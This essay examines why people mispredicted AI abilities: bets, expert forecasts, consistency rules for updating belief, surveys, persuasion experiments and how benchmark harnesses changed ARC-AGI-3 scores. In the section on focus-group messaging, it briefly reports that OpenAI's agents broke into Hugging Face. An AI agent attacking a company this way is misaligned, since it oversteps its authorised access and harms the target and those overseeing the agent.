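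Caplan first thought that his answers were in GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him that they weren't, and he then tested it on an exam from a new course that had no earlier exams. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. He compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who refused to believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

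On the first exam, GPT-4 got full marks on both questions about what a particular writer had argued, but only 3 out of 10 on whether licensing car mechanics would raise their wages, a question that requires applying basic supply and demand. Someone who had expected a text predictor to recall arguments better than it applied them would have been partly right. But on the second exam, GPT-4 got full marks for calculating how large a population must be before the cost of a pandemic policy exceeds its benefits.

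The result also depended on whose exam was used. *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, by a teacher at the University of Rochester, reports that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his second-year course, on which ChatGPT had scored zero. A sceptic who had bet on those questions would have seemed right, even though Caplan seemed wrong that same spring.

Barnett had also made a less optimistic forecast, offering a bet with a fellow researcher, at even odds, that AI would reach no more than one of several milestones before 2026. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the milestones included scores above 80% on every MMLU subject and above 90% on MATH. One of the two later commented on the same prediction-market page that his timelines had been too long and that he had not noticed that past trends suggested they would lose.

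### A biology exam and a set of research problems

Bill Gates had been meeting OpenAI's team for years when he set them a test in mid-2022. He asked for a model that, without special training on the questions, could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high school students take for college credit. He chose biology because the exam requires reasoning as well as facts, and he thought the task would take the company two or three years.

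That September, OpenAI showed Gates an early GPT-4 that got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and also answered six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave the model a 5, the highest possible score. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Gates's account of the meeting in *On overexcitable children*.

Gates published his estimate of two or three years in March 2023, after he had seen the result, so we have his memory of the estimate rather than a dated forecast. Fischhoff and Beyth's students mostly remembered having expected what happened, whereas Gates remembers being wrong. But astonishment can also make people remember their expectations as more wrong than they were, so his estimate may have been shorter than he recalls.

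If we accept the estimate, he thought a language model could do it but doubted it would happen so soon. Suppose he gave OpenAI an even chance of finishing within 30 months, and thought success was equally likely in each month if it hadn't already come. He would then have given about a 7% chance of success within three months, which is low enough for the demonstration to astonish him.

Some mathematicians expected AI to take much longer to solve FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, research-level problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, looked at some of the hardest problems and expected them to resist AI for at least several years. One of his reasons, a technical one, was that for many of these problems perhaps only a dozen papers contained anything relevant, so a model had almost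 nothing to learn from.

Epoch added a harder tier in July 2025, on which the best model scored about 5%. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 report by the outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Epoch's corrected version of that tier, and Epoch declared it saturated. The problems had therefore lasted less than two years. Tao knew better than almost anyone how hard they were. His point about the scarcity of papers was sound for a model that learns only from reading, but it applies less well to one that has also practised on many other problems with checkable answers.

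### Hofstadter and LeCun

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

In June 2022 Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* about absurd questions he and a colleague had asked GPT-3. When asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time in hours and minutes. He concluded that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. About a year later, after seeing newer systems, he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he found this traumatic.

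His 2022 argument relied more on the model's answers than on how it was trained. If he had made more use of the technical explanation, those answers would have been weaker evidence. A model that continues text has been trained on many quizzes in which a question about a record is followed by an answer giving the record, and on few in which the question is nonsense. GPT-3's answer might show that it couldn't recognise nonsense, or only that it was continuing the text as if it were such a quiz.

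Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, understood how language models were trained. In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called learning by filling in missing information "our best shot" at machine intelligence and described its success with language as unbelievable. But he thought text left out too much. His example was that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text explains this, because everybody already knows it, and that no language model, however large, would ever learn it.

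By 2023, OpenAI's models could answer the question correctly. One right answer is weak evidence, because people had discussed the example online and a later model's training data could have included those discussions. A tester can avoid this problem by changing the objects, for instance to a glass on a tray that someone slides along a counter. The prediction probably failed because text contains many scattered descriptions of trays, carts and trains, and a model can combine them even if no sentence states the rule.

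LeCun has since maintained the general claim. Citi Newsroom quotes him as saying that systems trained purely on text have no understanding of the real world. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in which he said that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI. In an interview for Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he said that language models will never manage everyday tasks that need some common sense and planning. The word "just" makes the second claim hard to refute, since developers have added a good deal besides scale. The third claim could be tested if someone listed the tasks it covers.

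LeCun (2026) recalls working for at least ten years on predicting what happens next in a video, hoping that a system trained this way would come to understand how the world works. He was surprised that a simple form of the same idea worked so well for text. According to LeCun and Manyika, video turned out to be much harder. LeCun had therefore expected prediction to teach a machine a great deal, but with video rather than text.

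### Limits reasoned from the design

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist argued from the loss function that larger models would make the strengths of small ones more reliable without adding new ones. Because the loss is logarithmic, raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 0.69, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model heavily for fixing its worst failures, so nostalgebraist expected a model to become passable at everything while still small, then improve at everything slowly.

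Few people knew the models better than nost, who had read tens of thousands of samples and ran a bot that had posted more than 80,000 times, using a series of increasingly large models. OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters named George Washington whichever president they were asked for, and that only much larger ones understood the order of the presidents. In the essay's experiment, nost gave small models a list of presidents with their dates in office, and the right name was often among their ten most likely guesses for the next entry.

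| Claim in July 2021 | Result |
|---|---|
| The loss will keep falling as developers add data and computation | Correct |
| Prompting greatly underestimates what a model can do | Correct, as later prompting methods and further training showed |
| Abilities grow gradually, with arithmetic the only known exception | Withdrawn in part by nost in November 2021, then partly supported by Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023 |
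| Larger models will automate routine language tasks | Largely correct |
| Larger models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not | Wrong on most measures, though the word "smart" leaves room for argument |
| Abstract reasoning will stay weak compared with other abilities, and little will come of it | Wrong for later systems, which also had reinforcement learning |

After learning of early results from BIG-Bench, nost corrected the claim about gradual growth. In a presentation of four example tasks, two improved smoothly and two jumped at around 100 billion parameters. nost also corrected a claim that nobody knew how much GPT-3 could do beyond what prompting revealed. A paper from four months before the draft had already described a better way to draw out such models' abilities, although nost knew of no results for models as large as GPT-3.

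One of nost's arguments could have led to the opposite forecast. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on many tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Nost wrote that either GPT-3 was far more capable than the tests showed, or the extra size had added hardly anything. Nobody could tell which from prompting alone. The essay's title and predictions lean towards disappointment, but later evidence suggests that GPT-3 had abilities the tests missed.

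In 2020, Steven Byrnes doubted that the transformer could become a general intelligence because of its architecture. GPT-3 passes its input through 96 layers of computation to produce a token. Byrnes thought that a fixed number of layers limited how long a transformer could search for an answer, whereas a person who is stuck can keep thinking. He called his confidence very low and said he had almost deleted the argument instead of publishing it.

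Byrnes's premise correctly described how the network produces a single token, but not what people could do by running it repeatedly. A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of working runs through those layers 1,000 times, and each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote.

He also argued that a transformer could not permanently learn a new concept from one good explanation, the way a physics student might. He thought it could use a concept from its prompt, but doubted that this would take it more than a couple of steps beyond ideas people already use. The first claim is hard for outsiders to test, because they mostly see what a model does with its prompt, and he expected it to do that well. The recent proofs of obscure theorems count somewhat against the second, though such proofs may need only familiar concepts. In 2023 he added a warning that readers should not assume he still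 agreed with most of what he had written. He didn't say which parts he had given up, so the warning doesn't retract any particular claim.

Both described the system mostly accurately but drew the wrong conclusions from this about what it would be able to do. A judge given the same explanation could easily have made the same mistakes.

### People who expected more

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern writes that he was highly sceptical of the idea when he first became interested in AI in 2004, and that by 2020 he had to admit its advocates had been right. GPT-3 surprised him too, and he made his argument for larger models only after seeing it, though he is often cited as someone who saw the abilities coming.

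His statements about the future were mixed. He thought models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful to build. He also thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. But within two years, DeepMind had trained Gopher and Google had trained PaLM, both larger than GPT-3. Elsewhere he asked whether people would soon be discussing models 100 times larger, trained on text and video together and practising thousands of tasks such as coding. The answer given in a note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes." It was a good question, but he made no prediction that could have turned out wrong.

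The early advocates of scaling at OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, have a stronger claim because they spent money on the idea. Gwern describes the company as a start-up betting on an idea that its larger rivals rejected. DeepMind and Google Brain had the computers, staff and budgets, but in his view they didn't believe that size alone would achieve so much. He thinks DeepMind expected to need a series of separate inventions, each modelled on some part of the brain. He inferred these beliefs as an outsider, partly from researchers' posts on Twitter, and the rivals may also have had commercial reasons for holding back. If he is right, leading specialists with much the same technical information reached opposite conclusions.

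OpenAI made a quantitative prediction about the loss, and GPT-3's loss matched it. We have no comparable prediction from before GPT-3 of which tasks it would be able to do.

Other optimists were just as confident but wrong. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Hans Moravec made a better forecast. Gwern credits him with estimating decades ago, from the falling cost of computing, that the first systems somewhat below human level would become feasible in the 2020s.

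Nobody has a full count of such predictions, so we can't say what share of confident optimists were right. Caplan's 95% is a guess at the failure rate for technologies in general. OpenAI's bet deserves more credit than a lucky guess because the company had measured the trend in the loss and said in advance that it would continue.

### Abilities the builders did not know about

According to a news report quoted in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023), Amodei told a conference that OpenAI had not anticipated some of GPT-3's abilities. The company found during training that the model could speak Italian and write Python. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also build websites in JavaScript. Amodei said that "You have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do.

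A technical explanation contains less information than the finished model. If the builders could miss an ability even when they had the model itself, we shouldn't expect a listener to work out a list of abilities from a description of the training.

However, people can miss an ability either because they never ask about it or because they ask and get the answer wrong. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI had asked whether GPT-3 could write websites. It had learned from web pages, many of which contain code, so a judge asked in 2020 whether such a model could write a simple page might have given it a fair chance. Amodei's examples are good evidence that people fail to think of the right questions, but weaker evidence that they would have answered those questions badly. He was also speaking from memory years later.

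Step-by-step prompting is a different case, because researchers had tested GPT-3 on arithmetic and reasoning problems from the start and seen it fail. They later found that a large model can solve many more such problems, without being changed, if the prompt leads it to write out its working first. Matuschak cites this as an ability that researchers discovered long after GPT-3's development.

In hindsight, someone in 2020 could have used the technical explanation to suggest asking a model to show its working, since the facts that answer Byrnes's argument were already available. One of Caplan's readers recommended this for his exams in 2023, after researchers had published the method. The reader's reason was that an AI that has to begin with "true" or "false" can't reason first.

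A failed test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a poor prompt can cause the failure. When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, its developers suspected its design, but according to nost, they had used a poor prompt. If nost is right, a judge who heard about the failure before anyone tried a better prompt would have lowered their estimate of GPT-3's ability for the wrong reason.

### Szilard and Einstein

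In a famous case from physics, an explanation was enough to convince someone. In July 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner visited Albert Einstein, and Szilard explained how a nuclear chain reaction might work in uranium. By Szilard's later account, Einstein said that he had never thought of it, but he saw at once what it implied. On 2 August he signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. Nobody demonstrated such a reaction until December 1942.

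Szilard's explanation had a simple mathematical core. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons. If each split leads on average to k further splits, then

splits in generation n = k^n

The reaction dies out if k is 0.9, but if k is 2, the 80th generation has more than 10²⁴ splits, and the total up to that point is about the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. A listener who accepts the formula and believes that k can exceed 1 can expect a huge release of energy without seeing the reaction.

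Szilard also had measurements. He had thought of a chain reaction in 1933, but for five years he knew of no element in which it would work, so the idea remained speculation. At the end of 1938, physicists discovered that uranium nuclei can split. By the spring of 1939, Szilard and others had found that each split releases about two neutrons, so k could be greater than 1. Physicists could also calculate the energy each split released.

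Language-model theory has no comparable way to derive a particular ability from the loss. In 2019 nobody knew what to measure in a small model to predict whether a large one would write working programs, or what value that measurement had to pass. Du and colleagues' tipping points look a little like k = 1, but they were found by testing models, whereas physicists derived k = 1 from the mechanism. A chain reaction also has essentially one outcome to predict, while a language model may do any of thousands of tasks, each of which might need its own theory.

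Even in physics, the explanation left some outcomes uncertain. Before the neutron measurements, Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, according to Szilard. Einstein's letter said that a chain reaction might become possible, that bombs were much less certain, and that a bomb might be too heavy to carry by air.

Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could build an atomic bomb. Gwern quotes Edward Teller, who recalled Bohr saying at a meeting in March 1939 that separating the rare form of uranium would require turning the country into a gigantic factory. When Bohr later came to Los Alamos, where the bomb was being built, he told Teller that the Americans had done just that. He had been right about the physics and the scale of the work, but had underestimated what a government would spend. LeCun's rivals similarly surprised people by spending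 far more on text prediction than most researchers had thought worthwhile.

### What a single record can prove

A single dated statement can refute the claim that anyone who understood the training would have expected these abilities. LeCun and nost both understood it, yet LeCun did not expect a language model to learn about the table, and nost did not expect larger models to reason. Caplan's bet can't refute the claim, because he never considered how the model worked. It is better evidence about people who rely on base rates.

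A single lost bet doesn't show that someone is a poor forecaster. Aaronson notes that Caplan had made dozens of successful predictions before GPT-4. Someone who makes ten independent bets and correctly gives each opponent an 11% chance of winning still has a 69% chance of losing at least one. We would need several AI bets to conclude that Caplan is too sceptical about AI, and a list of technologies that he hadn't chosen with hindsight to conclude that his 95% rule is wrong.

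Public changes of mind have a similar limit as evidence. Caplan and Hofstadter had reputations to lose, so we can probably believe them when they say they were surprised. But we can't tell from their later statements whether they were surprised because the explanation contained no warning or because they ignored the warning it contained.

These records can't show how common each kind of error was, because people mostly retell the surprising cases. To find out, someone would have to choose a group in advance, such as everyone who discussed GPT-3 on one research forum in 2020, and grade every prediction they made about a specific task.

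## How seeing a demonstration changes belief

A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after looking at the evidence, with each one weighted by how likely it is. If the evidence is a demonstration that may or may not happen, this means

probability now = (chance of seeing the demonstration × probability after seeing it) + (chance of not seeing it × probability after not seeing it)

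The claim can be true with the demonstration or without it. The two products are the probabilities of those cases, so they must add up to the probability that the claim is true.

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI will do most accounting work within ten years, but is 90% sure that the next model will be good enough to move them to 50%. Their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the model, weighted by how likely each is. Even if a disappointing model would bring them down to zero, that average is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 45%. Someone who believes 10% can give at most a 20% chance (0.10/0.50) to ending up at 50%.

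This rule allows large jumps in belief. A judge can go from 6% to 98% after a demonstration, as long as they thought beforehand that there was at most about a 6% chance of seeing one that convincing. But if a judge makes this jump for one ability after another, their initial estimates have been too low. People who say "I'll believe it when I see it" leave out how likely they think they are to see it.

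### Why people shift when they see what they expected

Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies this rule to people who become more worried each time a company releases a better model. Carlsmith, who had worked on AI risk for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was writing about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe rather than whether a model will gain an ability. The same rule applies to both questions, and several of his examples are about seeing an ability he had already expected.

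He first corrects a common misreading by pointing out that people can sometimes predict the direction in which they will change their mind. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise their confidence to 100%. There is also a 1% chance that the newspaper will lower it to zero, so their expected confidence is still 99%.

His main example uses GPT-6, a hypothetical future model in 2023. A person gives an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Their overall probability of catastrophe should be 42%. But the danger seems less real from a distance, so the same person might give 20% instead of 50% for the scary smart case, which brings the total to 18%. Then GPT-6 arrives, is exactly as smart as they expected, and they now put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. If they had agreed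 in advance to accept $30 for a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 was scary smart, they would now think the price was $20 too low.

Carlsmith explains this by saying that people can accept an argument intellectually while still expecting, at a gut level, that life will go on as normal. He had expected language models to improve fast, yet part of him was surprised when he used one. In April 2023 he read about 25 AI characters that lived in a game-like world and organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. He would have given a very high probability to seeing such an experiment someday, so reading about it shouldn't have changed his belief. A co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI risks to officials, described something similar in Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers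 for lawmakers*. He and his partner had always thought AI would be hugely consequential, but ChatGPT was still "a wake-up call".

Carlsmith found the same mistake in his own published forecast. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. This implies about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems exist, but he realised that when he met one, he expected to be much more frightened than 8% would justify. He soon more than doubled his estimate. Under the rule, nobody should think their probability has more than a 50% chance of doubling, or more than a 10% chance of rising tenfold.

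This limit is very strict for people who start with tiny probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. Someone who holds that figure can give at most a one in 50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. (Thorstad also doubts that estimating this risk makes good methodological sense, and the arithmetic doesn't answer that objection.)

### Objections to the argument

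The rule applies only if the later belief is a reasonable response to the evidence. Someone with a fear of flying knows they will think a crash is more likely once they are on the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate today. Carlsmith admits that deciding whether to trust one's earlier or later self takes judgement, but he usually trusts the later one because it has seen more. For AI abilities, whether to trust the later self depends on how reliable the demonstrations are.

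People can also have good reason to expect their worry to rise. In an example that Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, you have a 10% chance of dying, so your overall risk is 8%. A mile downstream, you will probably learn that the waterfall exists, which will raise the risk to 10%. Expecting this is consistent, but the two-point rise is far smaller than a jump from 18% to 50%.

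One reader of the essay also objected that some of the evidence was new. OpenAI had claimed in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would have cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so some people concluded that progress would soon have to stop. The doubling time later proved to be closer to 6 to 10 months, and the first scaling laws were also inaccurate. Models had therefore been improving more for each unit of computation than people thought, and someone who became more optimistic on learning this wasn't just reacting to a vivid demonstration.

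Another reader compared the pattern to financial markets, whose interest rate forecasts have often been wrong in the same direction for years. Reasonable forecasters can make such a series of errors while they are still learning how a slow process behaves. The errors look predictable once we know the trend, but the forecasters didn't know it at the time. A few revisions in the same direction are therefore weak evidence that someone's intuition lags behind the argument.

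Carlsmith also reports that his worry varies from day to day. A reader calculated how much variation a consistent person could expect. Someone whose estimate is 20% can give at most a 2/3 chance that it will rise to 30%, and someone at 30% can give at most a 7/8 chance that it will fall back to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, or about 0.5%. People whose estimates swing like this are probably paying attention to different parts of the evidence on different days, as Grace suggested.

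The absence of a demonstration should also change belief, but often only slightly. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines someone who thinks it equally likely that each new weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a nuclear strike or no chance at all. After three weapons and no strike, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. Similarly, if three models lack a rare ability, that is little reason to stop expecting it.

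One practical way to follow the rule is to decide before a release what each possible result would mean. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, for example, lists what the writer expected over roughly the next year and how to change course if the predictions failed.

### Researchers' dates before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts recorded a large change in researchers' expectations around the time ChatGPT appeared. Its survey asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines will be able to take over every occupation. AI Impacts calls the first of these high-level machine intelligence. The table gives the year by which each has a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined forecasts. The figures for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the latest from Portfolio's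 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put the wait at 37 years, so some accounts, including Portfolio, give 2059 for that survey.

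Researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then 13 years earlier in little over a year. During what AI Impacts calls the "eventful fourteen months" between the last two surveys, ChatGPT was released, two widely publicised open letters about AI safety appeared, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers may have reacted to their colleagues' alarm as much as to anything they saw a model do. The surveys also sampled different groups of people, so they don't show that any particular person changed their mind.

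Two other explanations for the change between surveys seem less likely. One is that the 2023 survey invited people from six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the new and old venues held similar views. The other is the wording of the question, which has a large effect. People who named a year gave dates half as far away (17 years) as people who gave probabilities for fixed years (34 years), but even 34 years is less than the 37 in the combined forecast of 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, which would affect the dates in every survey more than the change between them.

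It is less clear how firmly the respondents hold these beliefs. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, yet in 2023 the forecast dates for these two milestones were 69 years apart. The 13-year shift is small compared with that gap. Forecasts for the 32 individual tasks moved by only one year on average, but respondents expected most of those tasks within a decade, so there was less room for the dates to move.

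Only 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey responded, and it probably underrepresents those at the leading companies, because these companies now publish less. It dates from December 2024, so it can't measure how researchers reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026.

### Experiments on changing people's minds

Researchers can separate the effect of seeing a system from the effect of other events in the same period by choosing at random who sees it. In the closest experiment, described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, working under the AI had hardly changed people's views on governments using AI to make decisions, whereas factual information about the technology had changed them significantly.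 However, the experiment measured approval, and a person can become more convinced that AI is capable without wanting a government to use it.

Words alone can also have a large effect on beliefs about risk. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median probability of an existential catastrophe, if nobody restrains AI development, from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so the shift may not be typical or lasting. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts' agreement with various statements did not change significantly after they were given short readings. The experts may have already heard the arguments, or a short reading may be less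 persuasive than a talk and discussion.

One experiment taught people how developers train a language model, which is close to a technical explanation. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people acted as a model in training and scored higher on a measure of AI literacy than 133 people in a control group (55.2 compared with 51.4). Trust in AI fell in both groups, possibly because both sets of materials discussed its limitations. Trust is also a poor measure of what people believe AI can do. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing models as machines or tools changed how much people trusted them, but not which mental capacities people thought the models had.

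An account of a real event may persuade people who would dismiss a prediction. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which people rated arguments about the dangers of AI. In the first round, a message about the men who run the AI companies did not convince conservatives. Before the second round, the firm replaced it with the story of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new message was much more persuasive, and most participants had not heard of the attack. But the firm had rewritten the script between rounds and did not assign people to the two versions at random, so the story may not explain all of the difference.

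Officials seem to respond to stories too. Researchers at Purdue University studied US state legislators in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories about AI's social effects mattered as much to the legislators as expert information did.

These studies show that both facts and stories can change people's opinions, but they don't show how much more a demonstration does than an explanation. None of them asked people how likely a particular ability was, then asked again after giving them an explanation and again after showing them the system.

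### Guessing a system's other abilities from one success

A demonstration shows one system doing one task, and people use it to guess what else the system can do. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks called this mistaking performance for competence, and he returned to it after the release of GPT-4. Brooks explains in *What Will Transformers Transform?* that we know from experience which abilities go together in people. Someone who explains a tax law clearly can almost certainly count. An AI system may have combinations of abilities that no person has, so the same inference can fail.

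Brooks had asked ChatGPT how to run old software on a Macintosh with Apple's M1 chip. It gave him a clear explanation, several paragraphs long and presented as being for the M1. Every step was correct for the older Intel-type chip and wrong for the M1. A human expert who could write that explanation would almost certainly have known the difference.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this kind of guess. They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench, of how people who had seen a model get a question right or wrong judged where else it might succeed. The guesses followed consistent patterns, which the team could predict from the text of the questions. The team then compared the guesses with the models' actual performance. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable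 models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them.

For example, suppose a test contains 50 sums and 50 chemistry questions. People see the older model fail at chemistry, so they use it only for sums. After they see the newer model answer a hard chemistry question, they use it for everything.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Sums answered correctly | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
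| Chemistry questions answered correctly | 10 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Questions people give it | 50 sums | All 100 |
| Correct answers among those | 45 (90%) | 80 (80%) |
| Value if a mistake costs as much as a correct answer earns | 40 | 60 |
| Value if a mistake costs five times as much | 20 | −20 |

The newer model is better at chemistry and just as good at sums, but people trust it on too many tasks, so it does harm when mistakes have serious consequences. Vafa and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from their result how often this happens with current models. However, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people still overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks.

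People can make the same error with failures. Brooks listed foolish mistakes ChatGPT made with small numbers and spatial relations, and concluded that such models could not reason and had no model of the world. A person who made those mistakes would probably reason badly in general, but if an AI system's success at one task is a poor guide to its other abilities, then its failure at one task is too.

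### Choosing what to show

The people who present a demonstration usually choose it. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* describes an event where groups from 14 universities let congressional staff try tools that designed viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drone deployments. The centre said it hoped the exhibition would help persuade Congress to pass legislation. That aim is legitimate, but it gives an organiser a reason to show the most alarming examples that work. A company launching a product has a similar reason to show its most impressive ones.

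Choosing which attempt to show can remove most of a demonstration's value as evidence. Suppose a weak model completes a task on 10% of attempts and a strong one on 80%. If the audience watches one attempt chosen at random, the strong model is 8 times as likely to succeed. If the presenter can make 30 attempts and show the best one, the weak model will have a success to show 96% of the time, and the strong one almost always. The strong model is then only about 1.04 times as likely to produce a successful demonstration. The recording would still refute a claim that the system could never do the task, but it would hardly show how often the system succeeds.

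A model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training data, so testers try to use new questions. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The foundation keeps some of the games unpublished, so a high score on those is unlikely to come from memorised answers, but it still depends on the software around the model.

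### Two scores on one day

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same model on the same unpublished games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The tests used different harnesses, the programs that relay the game to the model and its moves back. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and software condensed long conversations so that it could continue.

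| Amount of reasoning | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter at its lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at its highest. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol was tested with the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was still very large, though much smaller than readers would have thought.

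TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. The adapter did not contain solutions to the games, and the reasoning it preserved was Astra's own. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that Sol scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense its conversations. Tripling Sol's 7.8% gives about 23%, so Sol would still have been far behind Astra with similar software.

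Both scores are real. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. A prediction that Astra would score "at least 90%" would have been right or wrong depending on which of the two was used, and few people would have thought to specify that. A demonstration can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

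In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run programs, and it built a maze solver for one game. ARC Prize warns that this set-up measures the model together with its tools, while the people who tested the games had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### When a success stops counting

Some people respond to a demonstration by deciding that the ability was never impressive. Carlsmith mentions the familiar attitude that if a machine can do something, it isn't real AI, though he thinks this attitude may be fading. He suggests that people imagine future AI as part of a strange world, so when a machine passes a coding interview and their own surroundings are as ordinary as ever, it doesn't feel like the AI they imagined.

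The consistency rule can help show whether such a change of standard is fair. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a system can plan as well as a person, and a 50% chance that it will pass a certain puzzle test. If a failure would lower their 10% to 5%, a pass has to raise it to 15%, because the average must remain 10%. If a pass would leave it at 10%, a failure should not lower it. Anyone who counted a model's low scores as evidence that it lacked an ability therefore has to count high scores on the same test as evidence that it has the ability, unless they have learned something new about the test.

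A demonstration sometimes teaches people something new. Deep Blue won at chess without general intelligence, so people were right to conclude that chess was a poorer test of general intelligence than it had seemed. But Hofstadter had guessed that winning would require general intelligence, and anyone who made that guess should count the result as a failed prediction.

Brooks has seen people take many successes as signs that human-level AI was near, including two chess programs, a quiz-show winner and several generations of self-driving cars. He quotes Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 that people first overrate a new subject and then, in reaction, "undervalue the true state of the case". He wondered whether he was undervaluing AI in this way. Caplan risked the same error when he relied on his base rate.

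ARC Prize handled the ARC-AGI-3 result better than most. It had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove a system had general intelligence, so it was applying a standard it had set in advance when it declined to call Astra generally intelligent. It also pointed out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of real life. And it admitted that its staff had been wrong to expect, before the launch, that AI systems would still need more moves than people even when they solved the games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

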